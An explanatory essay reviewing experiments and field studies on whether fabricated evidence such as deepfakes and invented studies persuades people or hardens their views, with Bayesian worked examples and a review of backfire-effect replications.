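# Does Fabricated Evidence Change Beliefs or Harden Them? What Experiments and Field Studies Show

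## What it means for evidence to change or harden a belief

Fabricated evidence is invented material that someone offers as proof of a claim, such as a forged document, a false statistic, a staged photograph or a synthetic video. People have long forged evidence, but phone apps now let people without special skills make videos of politicians appearing to say things they never said, and AI models can generate arguments for a claim in conversation with anyone willing to type back. Many people fear that a government or a party could use these tools to manipulate a whole population. Whether it could depends partly on the tools and partly on how people who already hold a view respond to evidence, real or invented.

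Scholars have long disagreed about whether contrary evidence can harden a belief. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter studied a cult whose predicted doomsday failed to arrive, and argued in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that committed believers who meet undeniable contrary evidence often become more convinced. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) argues instead that people on every side shift their beliefs slightly toward the evidence. To test either claim, a researcher must first decide what counts as a change in belief.

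### One clip, three viewers

During the 2026 race for a Senate seat in Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton released a realistic advertisement in which an AI-generated version of the Democrat, James Talarico, delivered some of Talarico's most controversial statements. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that the advertisement drew on real remarks but altered some of the wording and dropped some of the context. Because that advertisement mixed real and fake material, a clearer example is an imaginary, wholly fake clip in which a senator admits to taking a bribe. A supporter, an opponent and an undecided voter watch it. Before and after, each rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the senator took the bribe. That rating is the person's belief, meaning how likely they think a factual claim is to be true.

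| Viewer | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided voter | 40 | 55 | Persuasion |
| Supporter | 10 | 10 | No movement |
| Supporter, alternative reaction | 10 | 4 | Backfire |
| Opponent | 80 | 92 | Strengthening of a view already held |

Persuasion is a shift in belief in the direction the evidence points, compared with people who did not see the evidence. In a backfire effect, which Coppock calls backlash, contrary evidence pushes belief the other way, as when a clip of a senator's confession leaves a supporter surer of the senator's innocence. An opponent whose belief in the senator's guilt rises from 80 to 92 has been persuaded under this definition, despite already believing the senator was guilty. Both the supporter and the opponent have hardened, because each now holds a stronger commitment, meaning a belief or attitude tied to a person's identity, party or general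 view of the world.

The table shows that two camps can drift apart without any backfire, though observers sometimes infer backfire from the widening gap. If the supporter stays at 10 while the opponent climbs to 92, the gap grows from 70 points to 82, although neither has moved against the evidence. If both had moved up by 10, the clip would have persuaded both of them and left the gap unchanged. Coppock's book takes its title from this last pattern.

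How a viewer's belief responds to a clip is a separate question from why. If the belief stays the same or hardens, the cause could be motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, or a reasonable suspicion that the clip is forged.

### What forgers make, and the beliefs it meets

Researchers often sort fake video by how sophisticated the technique is. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, distinguish three forms. A decontextualised video is genuine footage under a false caption. A cheapfake is footage made misleading by simple editing, such as cutting it or slowing it down. A deepfake is video, sound or an image created or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

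Fabricated evidence against a politician can consist of invented testimony, without showing the politician doing anything. In late October 2026, two videos that experts linked to a Russian network attacked Democratic Senate candidates. According to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), one imitated a newscast and used photographs of a candidate's real former staff, including an ex-intern who called the claims under her name "completely made up". The other showed a supposed former student of Talarico, one of the candidates, confessing to camera. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged the newscast a fairly low-tech fake and the confession probably AI-generated. Viewers of either video have to decide whether to trust a witness as well as a picture.

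Fabricated evidence can bear on different kinds of belief. A partisan belief is one that divides supporters of rival parties, such as the belief that the other side's candidate is corrupt. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret plot of powerful people. Either may be a commitment, but many people only half-believe a rumour and would drop it without regret.

Scholars also use the word "persuasion" for a process. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing a person's capacity to reason, and deception is the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. Offering fabricated evidence is deception in this sense. The outcome measure records only how much a belief changed,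 so a 15-point rise counts the same whether an honest document or a forged one caused it. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" even in experiments about manipulation.

### The clip, the claim, the politician and the vote

David Rand, who has studied political video at MIT, used a stain remover advertisement as a comparison in MIT News' *Is watching believing?*. In the advertisement, a dirty shirt comes out of the wash clean. A viewer can ask whether that really happened or was a trick, and whether to buy the product, but the answer to one question doesn't necessarily determine the answer to the other.

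The senator's clip may affect whether a viewer believes that the senator said this on camera and whether the viewer believes that the senator took the bribe. It may also affect the viewer's attitude, which is how much a person likes or supports a politician, a party or a policy, and what the viewer does, such as voting differently, donating or passing the clip on. A supporter might accept that the clip is genuine but decide that the senator was joking. An undecided voter might spot the forgery but still suspect that the story is partly true. An opponent might believe the whole clip but still not vote.

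Experiments support these distinctions. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed Americans short video clips or written transcripts of the same clips. For one clip, they asked whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public college tuition should be free and, separately, whether respondents agreed. Video's advantage over text was noticeably larger for belief that the event had happened than for agreement with the message. Using belief in the event to measure persuasion would therefore overestimate video's effect on opinion.

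A forgery can also strengthen belief in a claim even when people find it less credible than other versions. Weikmann and colleagues showed Austrian participants one of four versions of a post about Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Three were false (a decontextualised video, a cheapfake and a deepfake) and supported the claim that she favours Christian refugees. Participants found the deepfake the least credible version, yet those who saw it believed the claim more strongly than those who saw the genuine video. Measuring credibility alone would have missed this effect. It appeared on a single question about von der Leyen but not on three broader questions about the EU and refugees, so the study shows that credibility and belief can diverge, but not how often they do.

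The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker that voters who recognise an advertisement as synthetic may still be left with negative feelings about the person in it. In *Do (microtargeted) deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021) found that a deepfake worsened attitudes towards the politician it depicted, but attitudes towards the politician's party stayed about the same across the whole sample.

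Action is even further removed from belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to persuade British adults to support and sign real petitions. The versions of the conversation that increased support most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers suggest that changing the minds of the unconvinced is a different process from mobilisation, which is getting people who already agree to act. If they are right, a study that measures only attitudes may miss the people campaigners most want to reach.

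### How researchers measure an effect

If the undecided voter goes from 40 to 55, the clip may not be the reason. Other news may have broken that day, or the voter may have answered carelessly the first time. Researchers deal with this by random assignment, which means they let chance decide who sees the material and who goes into a control group that does not. The two groups are then alike on average, so a difference between them larger than luck would produce is the effect of the material.

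The meaning of a result depends on what the control group did. Wittenberg and colleagues gave their control group no information, while Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a conversation with an AI model about a neutral subject. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs a set of cards to read that leaned towards one side. The Akbulut comparison therefore measures how much more a conversation moves people than slanted reading does, so people could have changed their minds even if the result were zero.

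The arithmetic is simple. Weikmann and colleagues asked participants to rate von der Leyen's integrity on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the genuine video gave her 4.06 on average, and those who saw the deepfake gave her 3.54. The effect is the difference:

3.54 − 4.06 = −0.52 scale points

Half a point on a seven-point scale is hard to compare with, say, six points on a scale of 100. Researchers therefore often divide by the standard deviation (SD), a unit of spread that shows how widely individual answers scatter around the average. Here the SD was 1.75 in both groups:

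−0.52 ÷ 1.75 ≈ −0.30 SD

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical deepfake viewer rated von der Leyen lower than about 62 per cent of those who saw the genuine video did. The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 802 people across four groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.06 to 0.98 points.

Percentage points cause more confusion, because researchers use them to measure two different things. If 30 per cent of a control group signs a petition and 40 per cent of the treated group does, the effect is a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of people who signed. In the experiments behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants marked how far they agreed with political statements on a percentage-point scale before and after talking to an AI model. An effect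 of 10 points there is an average change in position on the scale. Everybody could have moved by 10 points, or a tenth of the participants could have moved from one end to the other while the rest didn't move at all, so the effect does not necessarily mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Averages can also hide a backfire. If a clip raises opponents' scores by 6 points and lowers supporters' scores by 6, and the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero. Researchers can detect this by recording people's views beforehand and looking at each camp separately. Akbulut and colleagues do this, but their measure is cruder than the raw scores. They count a "flip" when someone crosses the midpoint of 50 towards the side being argued, and a "strengthening" when someone already on that side, or exactly neutral, moves further towards it. A move from 49 to 51 is therefore a flip,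 but a move from 20 to 45 is not, and someone who moves away from the argued side, from 20 to 5, is counted the same as someone who never moved.

All these figures describe people who were shown the material by a researcher. Outside the laboratory, most people scroll past. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it, and that most research on AI persuasion has looked only at the second step. The intention-to-treat effect covers both steps, because it is the average effect on everyone the researcher or campaign assigned to the material, including those it never reached. Suppose a campaign aims the von der Leyen deepfake at 100,000 people and 5 per cent of them watch it. If the watchers react as the Austrian participants did and the others do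 not react at all, the intention-to-treat effect is 5 per cent of −0.52, about −0.03 scale points, or less than 0.02 SD. The effect on those who watch is still −0.52 points, and the smaller figure is the average across all 100,000 people.

### From one fake to a whole population

A threat model is a stated account of who could do harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. For mass manipulation by fabricated evidence, the bare version is a chain:

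1. Someone makes the material, well enough and cheaply enough for the purpose.
2. It reaches people. Reach is the share of a population that meets a message in ordinary life.
3. Those people believe it, either the clip itself or the claim it supports.
4. Their views change, in the direction the maker wants.
5. The change lasts, through the following weeks and perhaps through the news that the material was fake. Psychologists call what survives such a correction continued influence.
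6. People act: they vote, stay at home, give money, take to the streets.

Each link needs its own empirical test, because strong evidence for one cannot make up for missing evidence for another. Losses also compound. If one in ten of the people who reach each of three successive links passes it, one in a thousand of the original group is left.

The chain is a simplification. A viewer who rejects a clip as fake may still think worse of the politician, which skips the third link, and a message that only rouses existing supporters skips the fourth. The chain also leaves out the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake. Nate Persily of Stanford worries more about this than about fakes duping people, which he told Walker is not the main harm of AI-made media.

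The October 2026 videos illustrate how far along the chain public information usually goes. Somebody made the videos and posted them on X, which removed the original posts and suspended the accounts. Copies stayed online, some with hundreds of shares. These facts establish the first link and a little of the second, but share counts don't show how many Ohio or Texas voters watched the videos or whether any of them thought differently afterwards.

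## How a reader should weigh evidence that may be forged

How much a voter should change their belief after watching a video like those depends on how likely such a video was to appear if its story were true, and how likely it was to appear if the story were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence, uses these two chances to calculate the change. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 5 per cent is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053.

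odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence gives no reason to change belief, however vivid it looks.

### What a clip is worth

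Take the senator's confession again. If the senator took the bribe, a genuine recording of the admission surfaces with probability t. If the senator is innocent, no genuine recording exists. Either way, somebody releases a forgery with probability f, and viewers cannot tell it from the real thing. A clip of a guilty senator can therefore turn up by two routes. Adding t and f counts the case where both recordings come out twice, so we subtract that overlap, tf. For an innocent senator only the forger's route is open, which gives

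likelihood ratio = (t + f − tf) / f

Suppose t = 0.3 and the viewer's initial belief is 5 per cent. If forgery is hard and f = 0.001, the ratio is 0.3007 / 0.001, or about 301, and belief rises to about 94 per cent. If forgery is easy and f = 0.1, the ratio is 0.37 / 0.1 = 3.7, and belief rises to only about 16 per cent.

Viewers should discount a genuine recording of a guilty senator as much as a fake, because the discount depends on what forgers could have done. Easy forgery therefore weakens every recording, including true ones, for viewers who know that forgery is easy. Viewers who don't know this still raise their belief to 94 per cent when they should stop at 16, and they are the ones a forger can fool. A politician who dismisses a real recording as AI-generated is in effect asking the audience to use a larger f.

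Viewers can restore some of a clip's lost evidential weight by checking it for forgery or finding a second recording. A check that catches nine fakes in ten and never flags a genuine clip cuts the effective f from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the likelihood ratio from 3.7 to 30.7 and belief from 16 per cent to about 62 per cent. Without that check, a second recording from a separate witness multiplies the odds by 3.7 again and raises belief from 16 per cent to about 42 per cent, provided that one forger could not have made both recordings.

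The model is crude, since t and f are guesses and real forgers choose their targets, but it is relevant to arguments about backfire. The top line is never smaller than f, so the ratio never drops below 1. This means a suspect clip cannot be evidence of innocence, though it may be worth nothing, as long as forgers are equally likely to fake one whether the senator is guilty or innocent.

### Two camps, one clip

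Supporters and opponents will often disagree about f, because it is partly a judgement about whoever released the clip. Suppose the supporter, who starts at 10 per cent, thinks there was an even chance of a forgery (f = 0.5), while the opponent, who starts at 80 per cent, puts f at 0.01. The supporter's ratio is 1.3, and belief rises to about 13 per cent. The opponent's ratio is 30.7, and belief rises to about 99 per cent. Both moved in the same direction and neither made a mistake, but the gap between them grew from 70 points to more than 86.

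The same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions when it depends on a third factor as well as the claim in dispute, and the two people hold different beliefs about that factor. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of an unfinished chess game. Two spectators agree that white is winning, but one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player. If the evidence depends only on the claim in dispute, and both people agree on how, their beliefs cannot rationally move in opposite directions.

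With the clip, the third factor could be who is behind it. A smear outfit might forge evidence mostly against politicians on whom it has nothing real. A supporter who is sure that such an outfit is at work might put f at 0.5 if the senator is innocent and at 0.1 if the senator is guilty. The ratio is then 0.37 / 0.5 = 0.74. The supporter's belief in the bribe therefore falls from 10 per cent to about 8, which is a backfire effect produced by correct arithmetic.

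Jern and colleagues apply the idea to the most widely cited experiment on polarisation. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not, and both groups became more confident in their views. A supporter who thinks that most experts disagree with them, and that researchers tend to find what they expect, has a reason to dismiss the opposing study as biased. With the paper's illustrative probabilities, such a supporter's belief that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80 per cent to about 88, while that of an opponent with the mirror-image beliefs falls from 20 to about 12. Nobody knows whether the participants reasoned this way, but the 1979 results cannot rule it out.

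A test with better control over people's assumptions gave mixed support. Jern and colleagues had 417 people diagnose an imaginary patient from two contradictory test results. In one version, where the background statistics made it rational to grow surer of the first diagnosis, 43 per cent did, compared with 22 per cent in a control condition. Many people still grew less sure, and in another version of the task this was the most common response.

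This explains how two viewers can split, but not why an electorate would split by party. If suspicion of smears were unrelated to party, some people in each camp would move up and others down, and the movements would cancel. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) supplies the missing condition, which is that the new evidence has to resemble the evidence on which people first formed their views. It discusses an experiment by Plous, whose participants read about a false alarm that put the United States on heightened nuclear alert for three minutes before officials caught it. Believers in nuclear deterrence came away surer that it was safe, and doubters surer that it was not. Most participants had already heard of the incident. Benoît and Dubra suggest that similar near misses had already made believers of people who care most about safeguards and doubters of people who care most about malfunctions,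 so another one strengthened both views.

The same reasoning applies to voters who have watched years of clips about a senator and split into two camps, one that took the clips for leaks and one that took them for smears. The two camps would be expected to disagree about the next clip as well. An unfamiliar kind of evidence, such as a set of bank records, might still divide individuals, but there is little reason to expect them to divide along party lines.

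### The rival account

The other explanation is motivated reasoning, for which Kunda made the case in an influential review in 1990. Taber and Lodge brought it into the study of political argument in 2006, with experiments in which people rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, expresses the idea as one extra term in Bayes' rule, which in odds looks like this:

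odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is 1 for an unbiased reader, above 1 when the conclusion is welcome and below 1 when it is unwelcome. A researcher who records only belief before and after the evidence cannot separate this factor from the likelihood ratio. For example, a supporter who moves from 10 to 13 per cent may have distrusted the source and given the clip a likelihood ratio of 1.3, with no effect from motive. The ratings would be the same if the supporter had given the clip a ratio of 3.7 and then marked it down to about a third of that because it was unpleasant.

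Asking people what they think of evidence doesn't reveal much about whether it changed their beliefs. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 1987 experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. They criticised the research more than men and lighter drinkers did, which looks like motivated reasoning, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A researcher who had collected only the criticisms would have concluded that the evidence hadn't changed the women's beliefs.

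Random assignment can also fail to isolate the effect of what readers want to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examine two standard designs. In one, everyone reads about the same research methods, but chance decides whether the conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the other, everyone reads the same information, but chance decides which party endorses it. Both designs change how welcome the information is and how well it fits the reader's existing beliefs. Even an unbiased person should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence, just as a doctor would be of a herbal cure for cancer. A difference between the groups therefore proves that something about the conclusion or the endorser mattered, but it doesn't prove that desire caused the difference.

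### Observations that would separate them

Researchers can separate bias from distrust of a source by fixing the likelihood ratio in advance. For *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues asked Americans to rate the truth of 16 political statements. After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, having been told that this signal was right two times in three. The likelihood ratio for a TRUE signal is therefore 2, so someone who thought a statement was 40 per cent likely to be true should move to 57 per cent. Anyone who moves too far when the signal favours their party, or not far enough when it doesn't, is showing bias that distrust of the source can't explain. The study mainly tested whether analytic thinkers are better at defending their side, as some researchers had argued. It found little sign of this, and people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up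 closer to the Bayesian answer.

Thaler's design is neater because it sets the ratio to 1. Participants answered a factual question, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which was more likely. Since they considered both directions equally likely, they could learn nothing about the source from the message. Yet participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that did not. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, and Thaler found it again with a new sample a year later. The uninformative messages also moved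 people's guesses further apart.

This is good evidence that motive affects the ratings, and it also suggests by how much. If the ratings are equally far above and below 50 per cent, a gap of 9 points corresponds to a motive factor of about 1.2 for welcome news and its inverse for unwelcome news. The design is clean but artificial, since few people get news as a message that their guess was too low.

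Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning with ordinary political information by varying the order in which people received it. Order makes no difference to a Bayesian's final belief, but a motivated reader can filter arguments as they arrive only if they already know which party backs the policy. Little and Nunnari showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans real state ballot propositions, with party endorsements either before or after a reason for or against. Endorsements swayed people heavily, but no more when they came before the reason than after it.

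A second study randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. A party label had not had this effect.

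The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Thaler picked topics on which the parties have stakes, whereas Little and Nunnari needed propositions with supporters in both parties, so partisans may have had little to defend. Their test would also miss a motive that had already shaped people's prior beliefs. A stricter experiment would change only what people want to believe. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that earlier studies had not cleanly done this.

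Readers can also test their reasoning without estimating trust. Under the standard Bayesian rule, the possible rises and falls in belief, weighted by their chances, average out to the starting belief. If the senator's clip never surfaces, for example, a viewer who thought a real one might have should become slightly less suspicious. With t = 0.3, belief falls from 5 per cent to about 3.6. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst uses this property to argue against most rational accounts of polarisation, because real people's opinions often drift in directions they could have predicted. A researcher who knows which clip is coming can predict that viewers will split without contradicting the rule. But a supporter who can predict becoming surer of the senator's innocence whatever comes out has broken it, however much they distrust the evidence. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst still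 defends such people, but gives up the standard assumptions to do so.

### What each account predicts about fakes

Invented material is useful for testing these accounts because nobody has encountered it before. Ryan and Aziz (2020) used fictional rumours to compare Democrats with Republicans, so that neither party could endorse more of them just from having heard them already. People still have prior beliefs about the target, however, and both accounts predict that they will more readily believe a fake that suits their side. The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when another factor changes.

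| Situation | Unbiased reader | Motivated reader |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted ally vouches for a clip that offends the reader's side | Moves a long way towards it | Still looks for a reason to reject it |
| The reader learns that forgery is cheap | Marks down clips against both sides | Marks down mainly the clips that offend |
| Someone proves that the clip is fake | Returns to the earlier belief | Drops an offensive clip at once but keeps some of the effect of a welcome one |
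| The reader wants a claim to be true but expects it to be false | Follows the evidence and the expectation | Leans towards the hope |

Readers can weigh the chance of forgery and still be swayed by what they want to believe, and the arithmetic suggests that this motive would show more when forgery is common. Suppose two people both start at 50 per cent, one pleased by the clip and one dismayed, with motive factors of the size implied by Thaler's result. When forgery is rare and the ratio is 301, both end above 99 per cent. When f is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.3, the pleased viewer ends at about 61 per cent and the dismayed one at 52. If motives of that size carry over to political video, the two camps' reactions should move further apart as forgery gets easier, even though neither camp has become more biased.

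## Whether contrary evidence makes partisans dig in

The belief that contrary evidence hardens people's views comes largely from two sets of experiments on American students, one about the death penalty and one about weapons in Iraq. Later researchers repeated both with more people and better measurement, and mostly found that views shift towards the evidence, if they change at all.

### The death penalty experiment

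Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read the two invented, conflicting studies. The student first saw a card giving only the result of one study and rated, from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their view. The student then read the study's methods and some criticisms of it, gave another rating, and repeated the procedure with the second study. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

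In their earlier ratings, however, after reading only the result cards, both camps reported moving in the direction of the evidence. After the study that found deterrence, supporters moved up by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4. After the other study, supporters moved down by 0.7 and opponents by 0.9. The camps diverged only after they had details and criticisms to argue with.

All these figures are students' own reports of how much they had changed. A student who says that a study made them more opposed may just mean that they oppose the death penalty, or that they disliked the study. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same question before and after and measuring the difference. According to the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), no replication that did so has found the two groups moving apart. Some individuals may still have hardened,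 since Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that people do move from a moderate to an extreme view after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

The experiment also had no control group. Every student read both studies, so nobody could tell what either study did by itself, or whether just thinking about executions for an hour would have had the same effect.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) repeated the experiment online and added the missing comparison. It randomly assigned 686 people to read two studies for deterrence, two against, one of each, or some other mixture. The 1979 result recurred among the 118 people who read one of each. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against, and each group thought the study supporting its own view was better done.

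A comparison of the randomly assigned groups, however, showed that people in both camps who saw two studies supporting deterrence favoured the death penalty more than those who saw two studies against deterrence. The difference on a seven-point scale was 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, based on the figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. The opponents' figure combines two estimates, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that contrary studies don't backfire than that they move both camps equally. It also shows that people can criticise a study and still be influenced by it, as Kunda's coffee drinkers were.

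### Weapons in Iraq

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler avoided both weaknesses. In 2005 they gave 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest a mock news report about a speech in which President George W. Bush had warned that Saddam Hussein might pass weapons to terrorists. A randomly chosen group read a version that added that an official investigation had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and no active programme to make them. All the students then rated how strongly they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

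Among conservatives, 64 per cent of those who read a correction agreed with the statement, compared with 32 per cent of those who didn't. Among everyone else, the figures were 13 and 22 per cent. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who encounter an unwelcome fact try to recall objections to it, and can end up with more reasons for their view than they had before.

The experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the doubling reflects the answers of about five people. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated it the next spring with 197 students and simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. But correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue backfired, raising agreement among conservatives from 36 per cent to 67 per cent. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research persuaded conservatives and centrists but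 not liberals.

In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) writes that backfire occurred in two of the five experiments in the series. He complains that journalists and other researchers turned this into a general rule that correcting people makes things worse.

### Larger tests

Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 politically charged issues, where backfire should in theory be easiest to find. They ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections backfired, according to *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020). An early version of the work had found backfire on one of 36 topics, again the Iraqi weapons, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016).

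Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer also reviewed the studies that had reported backfire. Where researchers attributed it to people defending their worldview, it almost always appeared in a subgroup, and the subgroup differed between studies. It appeared among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in one study, Republicans with a strong interest in politics in another, and people worried about vaccine side effects in a third. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will find some whose beliefs moved the wrong way by chance.

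Crude measurement can also make a correction seem to backfire when it hasn't. Suppose someone's real belief in a false claim is 3 out of 10, but their answers vary by a couple of points from day to day. They answer 1, read a correction that lowers their real belief to 2, and answer 4 the next time. The correction appears to have raised their belief by three points, when it actually lowered it by one. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces this noise. In the review, backfire appeared in 37 per cent of measures that used a single question but in only 8 per cent of those that used several.

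*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation directly. In two experiments, 920 people rated their belief in 21 false claims and did so again three weeks later. Only some read corrections in between. In the first experiment, an average of 13 per cent of people who read a correction raised their belief in the claim by at least two points out of ten, compared with 24 per cent of those who read none. A researcher without the uncorrected group for comparison might have reported the 13 per cent as backfire.

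Contrary evidence did not make belief in any claim rise more often than it rose in the control group. Apparent backfire was most common for claims on which the control group gave inconsistent answers from one session to the next. It was no more common for claims that people considered important or had strongly believed, although the theory of worldview defence predicts that it should be. The participants were ordinary online volunteers, so the result is weak evidence about activists or committed conspiracy believers.

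### How disagreement survives without hardening

In a doctoral dissertation based on 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found that people changed their minds in small increments and that most of the changes lasted at least ten days. Opposed groups usually moved by about the same amount, which is why both can follow the evidence and still disagree.

In Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment, participants watched videos arguing for or against an increase, then said what they thought the hourly minimum should be.

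| Effect on preferred minimum wage | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos for a rise | +$1.51 | +$1.22 | +$0.80 |
| Videos against a rise | −$1.38 | −$1.04 | −$1.05 |

Every group moved in the direction argued in the videos, and hearing the other side did not make any party more attached to its old position. Democrats responded to the case for a rise almost twice as strongly as Republicans did.

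Guess and Coppock's third experiment is the most relevant to forgery. In June 2016, within three weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people. Some saw charts attributed to an academic article by "Kramer and Perry", which did not exist. In one version, states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults, and in the other they had more. Support for stricter gun laws was 69 per cent in the control group, 72 per cent among people who saw the favourable charts and 62 per cent among those who saw the unfavourable ones. The invented evidence thus changed answers to one question a little, even on a subject where people had strong reasons to resist it, but neither version made much difference to a broader index of opinions about gun policy.

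Guess and Coppock point out that an average can still conceal some people for whom the evidence backfired. Experiments of this kind can show that backfire is not typical of Republicans or death penalty supporters, but not that it never happens.

### Facts and loyalties

Changing a partisan's beliefs does not necessarily change their vote. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020) tested a correction of Donald Trump's claims about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported, but it did not change how Trump's supporters felt about him. When the correction came with criticism from a member of Trump's staff, it had less effect on his supporters' beliefs.

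Partisans may accept a correction and still support their candidate for several reasons. Nyhan describes studies in which partisans accepted unwelcome information but blamed someone else, or updated their belief and then doubted the source. A simpler possibility is that supporters learned nothing new about the candidate from the correction. A voter who already assumes that politicians exaggerate can learn the true crime rate without learning anything about Trump. Support also depends on many other things that one wrong statistic doesn't change, such as taxes, judges and dislike of the opponent.

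The effect on policy opinions is less predictable. In earlier experiments that Nyhan and Reifler review, facts about schools changed people's views on education spending and teachers' salaries, but correcting people's estimates of the number of immigrants hardly changed their attitudes to immigration.

A supporter might believe a damaging clip and still vote for the senator, which could limit what a forger achieves. But in the Trump experiment, Trump had got a number wrong. Taking a bribe is more relevant to a senator's fitness for office, so a senator might lose more support if people believed a forged confession than Trump lost when his statistic was corrected.

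### The dispute over science corrections

A widely cited meta-analysis seems to contradict the finding that corrections work. Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined the results of many earlier studies on correcting false claims about science, and concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, not successful. The average effect (d) was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. In October 2025, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result came from pooling two different things.

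The studies in the meta-analysis made two kinds of comparison. The correction effect compares people who saw a false claim and a correction with people who saw only the false claim, to measure how much the correction helped. The persistence effect compares people who saw both with people who saw neither, to measure how much the false claim still affected people after the correction. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with the correction effects.

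For example, suppose belief in a false claim about a vaccine averages 30 out of 100 among people who never saw the claim and 70 among people who did, with a standard deviation of 20. Seeing the claim therefore raised belief by 40 points, or 2 standard deviations. The table gives the result for four possible corrections.

| Belief after correction | Harm removed | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Average, with persistence negative |
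|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | None | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 54 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 50 | Half | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 30 | All | 2.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

On this measure, a correction scores zero if it removes half the harm and −1 if it removes none. Chan and Albarracín (2025) interpret zero the same way in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, but they add that a negative score would signal backfire. In the example, a correction that lowers belief from 70 to 54 scores below zero even though it moved people towards the truth.

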